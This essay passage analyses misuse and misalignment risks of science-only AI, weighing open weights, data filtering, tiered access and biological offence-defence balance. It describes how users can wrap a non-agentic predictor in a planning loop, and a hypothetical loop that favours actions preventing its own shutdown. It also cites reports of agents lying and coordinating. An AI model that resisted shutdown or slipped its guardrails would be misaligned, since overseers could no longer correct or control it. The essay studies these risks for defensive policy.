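Developers could easily abuse this reasoning. If ten of them publish models in turn, and each model raises the chance of success by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6. The reasoning also assumes that others will publish equally capable models whatever any one developer does. That seems reasonable for general language models, given the four-month lag reported by Epoch AI, but much less so for a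 specialised tool that only one laboratory knows how to build.

Which argument applies therefore depends on the kind of science-only AI. Narrow design tools are cheap to train, and general language models can't yet replace them, so easy copying is the bigger worry. A STEM AI trained on scientific papers would know much the same science as an open language model, which strengthens the second argument. Scientist AI doesn't fit clearly under either argument. Few groups could afford to train one, since the design can't start from an existing language model and may need more computing power. But if its developers published it, anyone could copy the file for almost nothing, and its well-calibrated answers might be more useful than anything an open model offers.

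A laboratory trial could measure how much misuse risk a science-only system adds by comparing three groups. The first would have the internet, the second would also have the best open model, and the third would have both plus the science-only system. The difference between the second and third groups would be the added risk. Existing trials compared AI only with the internet, so their results would overstate what a new system adds if good open models already give much of the same help.

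Researchers would also need to know how hard it is for outsiders to reproduce a design tool. Epoch AI thinks the main constraint on biological models is the availability and quality of data. If a tool was trained on private experimental results, cheap computing won't help an imitator much, but general-purpose AI might. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) says that AI agents can already do some of the work of choosing and running biological tools, and may become able to help users rebuild parts of the restricted ones. If so, keeping a design tool closed would only delay its spread.

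The essay *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* says that the field still lacks basic measurements of what biological models can do, how quickly that is changing and which interventions would make a difference. Until researchers have those measurements, it seems safer to assume that a capable new design tool adds risk and to worry less about a system that mainly explains published science.

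### Leaving hazardous biology out of training

An open model would be safer if it had never learned the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can achieve this by filtering a language model's training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had the same design and amount of training but learned from different versions of the data.

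The filter began with a list of technical terms. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

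The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test whose harmless questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46% on this test, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a second format in which the model judged each answer separately.

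In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects stayed about the same. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, they resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, which matters for open models because many organisations adapt them for their own work.

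The researchers also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that errors would be even harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This failed, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test.

A filtered model could still use hazardous information if someone gave it the relevant text. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes the topic internally, helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model would help little in such cases, since a person with a search tool could find the text directly. The later study by Zhang and colleagues makes this less convincing, since beginners with only internet search did much worse than those who also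 had language models.

The experiment also used small models that had little knowledge even without filtering. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full public test, barely above the score from always picking the longest answer. A much more capable system might infer the missing facts from related science that the filter left in. Scientist AI would be a particularly severe test of filtering, because its purpose is to find theories that go beyond what is explicit in the data.

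Filtering training data conflicts with usefulness more for science-only AI that works on biology than for a chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge of harmless biology only at school and college level, and a model can do well at that level without knowing enough to help design a vaccine. Someone who wants help with an essay would hardly miss the 8% of documents they removed, but a virologist might need a large part of them.

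Filtering the training data could also weaken the Guardrail. Estimating whether an answer would lead to harm requires information about what makes it dangerous, so a Predictor trained without any hazardous biology would miss some of the worst requests. An operator could use a second model, trained on the unfiltered data, as the guard and keep its weights private, but this works only for a system that the operator runs itself.

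### Genome models and biological data

Some developers of genome and protein models have already left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI names two such models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3. About a third of the few specialised biological models with safeguards use this method. It is attractive for open models because it doesn't depend on controlling who uses them.

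However, the *Deep Ignorance* results may not carry over to these models. A text model learns about a virus from descriptions, while a genome model learns patterns in the sequences themselves, and related organisms share many of those patterns. Epoch AI cautions that people who hold the weights can sometimes restore an ability that developers tried to leave out. Excluding data probably makes misuse harder for someone without training in machine learning, but it offers less protection against skilled groups, who also gain the most from design tools.

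Tiered access, which reserves the most dangerous data for approved scientists, would also limit what models can learn. Two of the projects described here already restrict sensitive information in a similar way. Epoch AI left the details of each model's safeguards out of its published database and shares them with people who have a legitimate reason to ask. Researchers have to apply for access to a collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter.

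Narrow restrictions might affect few projects. Epoch AI identified the training data of 1,009 biological models. The most common source, used by 159 models, was a public archive of protein structures. Only 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. But Axios notes that RAND's proposals would put protections on some of the tools and datasets behind today's medical advances.

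O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine exclusion with tiered access in a closed system. A developer could train a model without the hazardous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then use the database while other customers used the same model without it. This is one of the more promising ideas for science-only AI. The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use whatever text it is given, and this design uses that ability to serve legitimate scientists. It would still depend on good vetting of users.

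### What openness is worth

All of these restrictions have drawbacks, and for most biological models, closing them would probably do more harm than good. Scientists use open models to check one another's results, adapt a tool to a new problem and work on data that they can't send to an outside company. ESM-2, an open model of protein sequences, is the base for 58 of the models that Epoch AI counted. Many of those projects might not exist if every group had needed permission or had to train its own base model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, accepts that AI could aid biological weapons development, but its *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* warns against unduly constraining the scientific benefits.

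Open weights also help people study safety. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could investigate what the missing data had changed. Scientist AI would need similar scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues want researchers to train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones, and outsiders could check that work much more thoroughly with the weights. Publishing them might therefore lower the risk of misalignment while raising the risk of misuse. A developer could get much of the reduction in misalignment risk without the added misuse risk by giving a limited number of independent teams access on secure computers.

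Open models also have the political benefit of spreading power. If one company or government controls the best scientific AI, it decides who benefits and gains the kind of lead that Hubinger thought could become decisive. This is a strong reason to publish tools for ordinary protein engineering, but a weaker reason to publish a tool that could help a skilled group make a pathogen more dangerous, because one bad user could then harm people everywhere. A sensible rule would make openness the default and restrict a model only when it poses a specific, documented danger. The Global Risk Index is a start on identifying such dangers, and its results suggest that few models would need to be restricted.

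Even a closed model stays closed only while its developer can protect the weights. A thief can use the model as freely as someone who downloads a published one, and the public may never learn that the copy exists. States are probably the most capable thieves, and they are also the attackers that vetting is least able to stop. A small science-only model on a university server would presumably be easier to steal than a frontier agent at a large company. Keeping the hazardous material in a separate database would limit the damage, unless the thief took that too.

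## How a user can turn a non-agentic system into an agent

Anyone who can question a Scientist AI freely, whether they downloaded it, stole it or pay for it, can make it part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues point this out in their 2025 proposal and write that one way to do it would be to feed the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query. They warn that a user might create an agent by accident, and that hostile actors might do so deliberately. A person could therefore bring back the danger the design was meant to remove, so the risks of misuse and misalignment are not independent.

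The formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues made in 2026 doesn't cover users who turn a non-agentic system into an agent. They state that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor in an agentic system, and they leave safety cases for such systems to future work.

### Why a predictor in a loop behaves like a planner

A dangerous agent combines intelligence, affordances and goals. A good Predictor already has the intelligence, and whoever runs it can supply the other two without changing the Predictor itself. The user states a goal, carries out the action that the answers favour (or lets software do it), and includes the result in the next question. The growing record of results serves as the memory that the designers left out.

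Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, $a$ a possible action and $g$ the outcome the user wants. A good Predictor can estimate how likely $g$ would be after each action, so the user can pick the action that makes it most likely:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(g \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)).$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that somebody takes the action, rather than just seeing it happen. Repeating this choice after every new observation is planning. The preference for $g$ comes from the maximisation, which the user added, and not from the Predictor.

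Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who observed that a tool and an agent can do the same calculation to find the best action. The tool then displays the action, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can separate the two steps and choose to display the answer. But the same separation lets a user have other software carry out the answers that the system displays.

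Honest predictions can then produce behaviour that people fear from misaligned agents. Suppose a company runs such a loop to finish a research project by December. The Predictor correctly estimates a 60% chance of success if staff can shut the program down at weekends and a 75% chance if they can't. A loop that always picks the option with the higher estimate will favour actions that keep it running, even though nobody trained the Predictor to preserve itself and all its answers were true. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that such *instrumental goals*, which are useful for reaching almost any other goal, could return whenever people ask for plans of action, and that if a goal is hard to reach safely, searching for a plan may turn up loopholes in the safety rules.

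*Tools want to become agents* explains how a user could turn a tool into an agent without intending to. The user asks the tool for the best realistic plan, given the resources they have. One of those resources is the AI system itself, which may be better at the work than any employee. The best plan may therefore put the system in charge of carrying it out.

The Guardrail could stop some of these actions if whoever builds the loop includes it. Under the 2025 proposal, the guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards and would reject requests that conflict with the safety rules. But refusing to act is not always safe. A program that controls a chemical reactor can't simply stop halfway through a reaction. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the later paper that an agent needs a cautious default action.

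Current systems are not very good at predicting the consequences of an agent's actions. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a world model to make these predictions for agents built on seven models, which they tested in two safety environments. Giving the predictions a larger role did not steadily make the agents safer, and it could reduce the number of tasks they completed. Safety predictions were much worse over long horizons than short ones.

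These results suggest that a loop built around a present-day predictor would plan poorly over long horizons, though checking what happened after each step and querying the predictor again would help. They also suggest that a guard would miss harms that take many steps to develop. A more accurate Predictor should improve both planning and guarding, but a hostile user would use it only for planning.

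### Why ordinary customers would want agents

Most people who turned a science-only AI into an agent would probably be trying to save time. Gwern argues that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks a navigation app for a route would rather get to the destination without driving. Companies that let a system act will therefore tend to outcompete those that have a person approve every step.

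The advantage of removing the person depends on how much of the total time they account for. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed while the supervisor stays. In science, the advantage varies more by task. If an experiment takes two weeks and approving it takes an hour, removing the approval saves about 0.3% of the time. If a simulation takes a minute and a scientist spends an hour checking the result, removing the scientist makes the process about sixty times as fast. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest in mathematics, programming and computational design, and it should spread to laboratory work as robots make experiments faster.

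Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than non-agentic systems. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it can always do at least as well, though Gwern notes that it must learn when acting is useless. This argument is about performance, and a customer who cares about safety may accept a somewhat worse system.

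Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in their 2025 design, which includes a separate generator that proposes experiments in proportion to how much their results should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment yields no information when both predict the same result, and one bit when they predict opposite results with certainty. The generator favours the second kind of experiment, whichever theory its users hope is true. This gives Scientist AI some of the advantage Gwern describes without giving it a goal such as curing a disease or making money.

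The research cycle of a science-only AI is already a loop in which the system proposes an experiment, people run it, and the results go into the next round. Bengio and colleagues see a risk that a system built to gain information might tamper with the sources of that information, and they propose formulating the problem in a way that rules this out. A laboratory could gradually replace its staff with robots, without any bad intent, and nobody would then check each experiment before it ran.

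Developers are under the same commercial pressure. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio accepts that most leading laboratories still bet on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

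Even the developers of Scientist AI expect it to be part of systems that act. LawZero says that when such a system needs to search or use tools, separate code that people can audit will do this behind a guardrail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself if hostile actors turned a non-agentic system into a dangerous agent. They thought a Scientist AI converted into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for research on safer agents. So the possibility that hostile actors could convert a non-agentic system gives developers a reason to convert it themselves.

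All of this affects $A'$, the expected harm from misalignment under restriction. If $A'_0$ is the harm expected from the restricted system alone, $n$ is the number of agents that people build around it, and $r$ is the average expected harm from unintended behaviour by each, then

$$A' = A'_0 + n \times r.$$

The work on honest prediction reduces $A'_0$, access rules mainly reduce $n$, and the Guardrail reduces $r$. A few hostile users may build the most dangerous agents, but ordinary customers could contribute more to the total because there are so many of them. For example, ten hostile agents, each a hundred times as dangerous as a customer's agent, would add less to the total than ten thousand customers' agents would.

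*llms as a planning overhang* describes tool-like language models as a boost to agents that arrive later. It considers the surprising conclusion that researchers should speed up agents and slow down tools, so that influential agents appear before the planning tools become too good. This makes sense only if agents are inevitable and early ones are weak enough for people to learn from safely. It also gives up the benefits of having good predictors first, including their use in checking agents. The argument is a better reason to control who can connect a predictor to other software than to speed up agents.

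### Whether restricted knowledge resists conversion better

A loop can supply goals, memory and a way to act, but it can't supply knowledge that the system never had. A STEM AI in a loop could plan a series of chemical reactions, but it could not work out how to recruit a helper, deceive an inspector or persuade an operator to leave it running, because it can't predict what people will do. Limits on knowledge therefore seem to withstand this kind of conversion better than limits on agency, because if a system was trained without a goal, anyone can add one in a sentence.

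The resistance is weaker against a user who combines systems. General language models contain a lot of information about people, and many have open weights. A user could have one of these handle the human side of a plan and use the STEM AI for the technical side. The combined system might work less well than a Scientist AI in a loop, because neither model would have the knowledge needed for the whole plan, but the STEM AI's lack of knowledge about people would no longer limit the system much.

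A user with the weights could also train the system further. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises the possibility of training even "blind-to-the-world" AIs on real-world data to become general agents. This takes computing power and some skill, whereas building a loop around a Predictor does not. Human behaviour is a much wider subject than the hazardous biology in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so teaching a system a full model of it should take more text, though such text is also much easier to find.

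Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that narrow knowledge reduces the risks of agency but doesn't eliminate them, and that several narrow agents might collude. Their narrow laboratory versions of Scientist AI are non-agentic and also have narrow knowledge, so they should be harder to turn into a general agent than either a full Scientist AI or a narrow agent.

This resistance protects mainly against misalignment. A converted STEM AI that can't deceive anyone could still be excellent at automated chemistry. Someone who wanted a weapon might need that ability, and could do the deceiving themselves.

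### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

If a malicious user sets up an agent that then resists being switched off, the harm is partly misuse and partly misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that people should stop dividing AI risks into these two categories. He says that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them mostly by telling them to do something on their own. What follows will look much the same as when an AI system decides to do it by itself, "except for the very first bit".

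Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps too. Monitoring AI behaviour takes much the same infrastructure as monitoring user requests. Detecting an AI that is waiting for the right moment to change its behaviour resembles detecting a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger planted in a model. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, since in both cases an input causes a system to do something bad. Bengio and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that misalignment may also be involved when a malicious user gets dangerous knowledge out of a model despite its safety training.

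Ngo argues that, for governance, who is involved matters more than whether a risk is labelled misuse or misalignment. People who worry about terrorists making bioweapons may want to keep models closed. People who worry more about states may prefer open models, because states will have the technology anyway and others could use the models for defence. Similarly, a misaligned system on a single server in the Bahamas poses a different problem from one deployed throughout a major military. Ngo proposes talking about *misaligned coalitions*, groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. He says it is often unnecessary to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

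This works well for a Scientist AI that somebody has put in a loop, but badly for the molecule predictor. A poisoner reads a toxicity score and does everything else by hand, so the system has no autonomous behaviour to monitor and no hidden plan to find. The useful precautions all concern the user. Ngo assumes that misuse means giving orders to an agent, but a science-only system could provide a lot of technical uplift without acting. His definition of a coalition also poorly fits a lone poisoner, who may want to kill without seizing power.

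The distinction between misuse and misalignment also matters when people choose a design. Removing goals from training reduces misalignment but leaves most misuse possible, and nobody could explain that tradeoff using a single category for both. The incidents of 2026 also support separating the two. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped whether or not a person had ordered the attacks. But deterrence could not have worked, because there was nobody to deter, and the way developers reward agents in training matters much more when nobody gave the order. Ngo is therefore more persuasive about containing an agent that is already acting than about preventing the harm.

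A more moderate approach keeps both categories and lets them overlap. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment among several families of scenarios that can occur together. Some cases still fit neither label well. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. For example, a company might remove the Guardrail from its loop to save money. It doesn't intend harm, but it knows the risk, so the result is hard to call an accident.

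### Whether catastrophic misuse requires autonomous AI

Some contributors to AI safety forums accept the distinction but doubt that misuse could ever be the main danger at the largest scale. They argue that AI would have to be very powerful before people could use it to cause human extinction, and that by then what such systems do on their own would matter too. In their view, misuse becomes important if alignment turns out to be easy, but preventing it won't save anyone if alignment is hard.

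Science-only AI is an attempt to increase technical ability without increasing autonomy. A narrow design tool could become far better than any human at proposing molecules and still be unable to do anything else. Running it in a loop would speed up the search for molecules, but the tool still couldn't acquire money or escape from a laboratory. If it helped a state build a catastrophic weapon, the harm could be enormous despite the tool's low autonomy, because the state's own scientists and soldiers would do the remaining work. Such a weapon might not be able to cause human extinction, but an attack that killed millions would still matter a great deal.

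The assumption is much more plausible for a full Scientist AI. A Predictor that understood science and people well enough to help someone threaten all of humanity would also be capable enough to make an agent loop built around it dangerous. Its developers could not treat misuse as the only remaining problem unless they could keep users from building one.

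## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in biology

Vaccine makers and public health agencies would use a science-only AI too, so the risk of misuse depends on what the system gives to both sides. Earlier, the expected number of successful attacks was $N \times P$, the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a successful attack does harm $H$ on average, then roughly

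$$U' = N \times P \times H.$$

Uplift studies measure changes in $P$. A system that doubles $P$ but also helps doctors halve $H$ leaves the expected harm unchanged. Good defences might also lower $N$. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that people who want mass death for its own sake will give up only if they believe every method available to them would fail.

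The *offence-defence balance* is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same effort. It is hard to judge in biology because both sides often want the same facts. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information used to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*).

### Why attack may be easier

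*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives three reasons to expect defence to lag even when both sides have AI. Microbes can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a countermeasure. Repairing a living body takes a deeper understanding than damaging one, and a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe for healthy people. Attackers can also choose a single threat, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.

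The last reason matters most when the attacker is well informed. Suppose defenders have good countermeasures for 95 out of 100 possible threats. An attacker who picks a threat at random will face a countermeasure 95% of the time, but one who knows which five threats lack countermeasures can always pick one of those.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that many viruses still have no cure. It compares biology with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which never produced a reliable shield despite heavy spending. The paper recommends spreading dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. Under that rule, whether developers should publish the weights of a science-only AI would depend partly on whether it helps attackers or defenders more.

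Defenders have advantages too. They can work openly, hire thousands of specialists and share their results, while an attacker has to hide. They also have legal access to the best systems, and under tiered access a vaccine laboratory could use abilities that the public version lacks. Governments can spend far more on biology than any terrorist group can.

Better AI may not be enough for defenders, however. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. If finding a cure is harder than designing the agent, a modest lead in AI won't make up the difference. The lead could also disappear if the tools approach a ceiling on performance, because models anyone can download would eventually be nearly as good as the best.

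Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, citing death rates in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in technology. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that this stability is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nuclear weapons made attack far more destructive, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945.

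### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

People usually talk about the balance as a fixed property of a technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, treat it as something that can change as both sides invest more. They write the attacker's expected success as a function of the attacker's investment $A$ and the defender's investment $D$:

$$E[S] = F(A, D).$$

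One of their examples is about software. A program has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes $D$ of them. As long as neither side has found them all, the attacker can expect to have

$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N - D}{N}$$

flaws that still work. If the program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls back to 1.6 at eight and to zero at ten. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

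Garfinkel and Dafoe trace this pattern to four conditions, which are together enough to produce it:

- An attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender fully covers.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find points with little cover.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but a success at one point is enough to matter.

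The second condition probably fails for missile defence. Interceptors sometimes miss, and defenders can't fill the sky with them because they would interfere with one another. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many of the attacker's get through, however much the two sides spend.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. If defending against them means developing a vaccine or drug for each pathogen, biological defence resembles missile defence. Defenders can't list every threat and address each one, and any countermeasure might fail. If each attack has a 1% chance of getting past the countermeasures, then on average ten attacks produce 0.1 successes and a thousand produce ten.

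If defending means blocking transmission, biology looks more like the software example. There are many possible pathogens, but they pass between people in only a few ways, and one of the most important is through the air in shared rooms. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so measures that prevent most infections can be enough. This weakens the argument that defenders have to protect everyone.

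The threshold matters only for contagious diseases. The poisons someone might find with the molecule predictor do not spread from person to person, so there is no chain of infection to break.

Even if defence eventually wins, a science-only AI that sped up attack and defence equally could increase the danger for a while. Few buildings have strong protection against airborne disease today, so the world is at an early stage, where attackers still gain when attack and defence both improve.

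### What fifty days are worth

Delay matters so much because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every $d$ days and nothing slows them, then over a delay of $T$ days they grow by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}.$$

If cases double every five days, an outbreak grows by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, in 100 days, but only by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, in 50 days. Cutting the response delay from 100 days to 50 therefore makes the outbreak about a thousand times smaller when the response takes effect.

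This calculation leaves out several things that matter in a real outbreak. The first is that a virus eventually runs out of people to infect. If an outbreak starts with 100,000 cases, a million-fold increase would mean 100 billion cases, about twelve times the world's population. By day 50 there would already be about 100 million cases, so the number on day 100 could be at most about 80 times larger.

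People also change their behaviour when they are afraid. If they avoid one another enough to lengthen the doubling time from five days to ten, growth over 100 days falls to a factor of $2^{10}$, the same as if the response had come in 50 days. They may later tire of the precautions and drop them, which speeds up growth again.

Manufacturing and distribution delays reduce the benefit of approving a vaccine quickly. If regulators approve a vaccine on day 50 but it takes 30 more days to produce and deliver the doses, cases double six more times and the outbreak grows another 64-fold. In practice, doses also arrive gradually, and some countries get them much later than others.

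Esvelt argued in 2022 that scientists could design an effective vaccine within 24 hours of sequencing a new virus, but that testing, approval, manufacture and distribution could not keep up with its spread. The American and G7 plans aimed to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing. Within 100 days of being sequenced, the Omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half of those in Europe. A less contagious virus would leave more time to respond, but an attacker might shorten that time by starting an outbreak in several places at once.

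The first COVID-19 vaccines had a similar gap between design and authorisation. Moderna settled on its design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Better design software would have saved very little of those eleven months.

Suppose a 100-day vaccine response consists of one day of design, 49 days of testing, and 50 days of manufacture and delivery. If AI made design instantaneous, the vaccine would arrive a day sooner. If cases double every five days, there would then be about 13% fewer of them when it arrived. Halving the testing period would mean about 97% fewer. An AI that predicts toxicity well might shorten testing a little by ruling out bad candidates early, but regulators would still want to see how the vaccine affects people.

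### Defences that work against any pathogen

Some defences don't require anyone to know which pathogen is coming. Esvelt thinks governments have neglected these defences, and notes that more than two-thirds of the money requested for an American pandemic plan was for biomedicine. He would spend much more on detecting outbreaks early and preventing infection.

His detection system relies on the fact that pathogens that can cause a pandemic carry genetic material, which becomes more common as they spread. Laboratories would sequence all the DNA and RNA in wastewater from airports and search for fragments that grow exponentially. With a single site, they would have to wait until the growth was visible there, but with a network they could look for the same fragments appearing in several places. Tests for particular pathogens are more sensitive, but they miss anything nobody thought to look for.

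Esvelt estimated that sequencing wastewater at all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. A basic global network covering major air hubs might cost tens of millions. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means the response begins with one-sixteenth as many cases.

The US government's BioWatch programme, which is meant to detect the release of biological agents in cities, has had less encouraging results. The Federation of American Scientists reports that false alarms, often from naturally occurring microbes, have undermined trust and complicated the response. A system that looks for exponential growth should avoid some of these false alarms, since a harmless microbe at a steady level wouldn't trigger it. However, ordinary winter viruses also grow exponentially for a while, so experts would still have to decide which signals are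 dangerous.

Protective equipment would keep society running if an outbreak spread anyway. Esvelt wants powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask, for the people who supply food, water, energy, healthcare and policing. He estimates that these workers, together with those in critical manufacturing, make up about 10% of the American population. By his rough estimate, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and a good respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six of them. People also have to be willing to wear the respirator for a whole shift. In 2022, nobody had developed cost-effective equipment that met his standard, though he thought doing so probably required no fundamental advances.

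People have to do less to benefit from cleaner air. Better ventilation and filters already help, but upgrades are expensive and can be noisy. Esvelt is most interested in *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light at wavelengths between 200 and 230 nanometres. It kills viruses and bacteria, but the outer layers of the skin and eyes absorb it before it can reach living cells underneath.

Each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules of this light per square centimetre removes about 90% of the infectious germs it reaches. When Esvelt wrote, an American standards body recommended no more than 478 millijoules per square centimetre on the skin per day. Spread over eight hours, that is about 1 millijoule a minute, enough for a 90% reduction every minute or two. Two people in conversation breathe each other's air within seconds, so the light might not protect them from something as contagious as measles. Esvelt noted that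 nobody had yet tested how well the light blocks transmission among people, and that there were few long-term safety studies.

Unlike a stockpiled vaccine, clean air is useful every winter. Esvelt estimated that common infections cost the US about $2,000 per worker a year, and that the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, their infections cost $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent at least half of that loss to pay for themselves. That seems unlikely, since people catch many infections elsewhere. Prices may have fallen since 2022. The title of The Cognitive Revolution's *Let There Be Germicidal Light* mentions a $500 fixture, though that price isn't directly comparable with a yearly cost per area.

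Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies like these ahead of more dangerous ones, an approach he calls *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times as bad as COVID-19. Filtered air has already reduced transmission, and pocket devices test the air for the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over in two months, within weeks of the first instructions for making a vaccine.

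The story is fiction, and real people might ignore the beeping, but the arithmetic is reasonable. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtered air prevents half of those infections, and masks and isolation prevent 40% of the rest, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. No single measure would achieve this alone, and none requires a cure. In the tenth round of infection, each original case leads to about 0.35 new cases, compared with about 59,000 without these measures.

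Buterin also wants defences that do not depend on a trustworthy central authority. He points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. An air filter in a school, unlike a set of access rules, works even if the officials in charge are careless or corrupt. Poor schools may still need a government to pay for the filter, though.

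### Where faster science helps

AI is already useful for designing countermeasures. The phage work described earlier produced a mixture that killed bacteria resistant to the natural template, and protein design tools can propose candidate vaccines and antibodies. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that laboratory tests are too slow and expensive to keep up with what the models propose. If a model produces 10,000 candidates, a laboratory that can test 100 a week needs almost two years to test them all. A model that ranks the candidates more accurately helps because the laboratory can test the best ones first, whereas a faster model doesn't help.

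The paper proposes AI models that design safe countermeasures on demand, rapid simulations to screen them, and factories that could switch from research to emergency production within days. The factories would be the hardest part to speed up with software.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI does help people misuse biology, but mainly with digital tasks rather than physical ones. The same limit applies to defenders, though it may hurt them less, because a vaccine company already has the laboratories and staff to act on a good design, while a novice attacker does not. Skilled attackers with their own laboratory would also benefit, so the defenders' advantage is largest against attackers who were already the least capable.

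Defences are being deployed more slowly than they are being designed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which covers resilience to many kinds of AI risk, finds that many measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. It also finds that known spending on them remains small compared with spending on AI itself, which included $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. AI developers bear only part of any harm their systems cause, so they have limited reason to pay for defences. Governments have begun to act. The Federation of American Scientists describes a US Defense Department initiative on AI for detecting biological threats, and Britain is funding its AI Biosecurity Lab. Both efforts are at the announcement stage, so there is little evidence yet of how well the defences will perform.

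Faster science helps defence only where science is the slowest step. Germicidal light, for example, faces several kinds of obstacle. Esvelt estimated that light-emitting diodes at these wavelengths would have to become at least 50 times as efficient to compete with existing lamps. A science-only AI might help a great deal with that, because it is a problem in materials science and engineering. Safety testing is harder to speed up, because studying the effects of a year of exposure on people takes a year. Adoption is mostly a social problem. In an interview from the show Complex Systems, republished by The Cognitive Revolution, two people who work on the lamps disagreed about how to spend a first million dollars, but neither put research first. Gurevich chose public awareness and Belenky chose trial installations.

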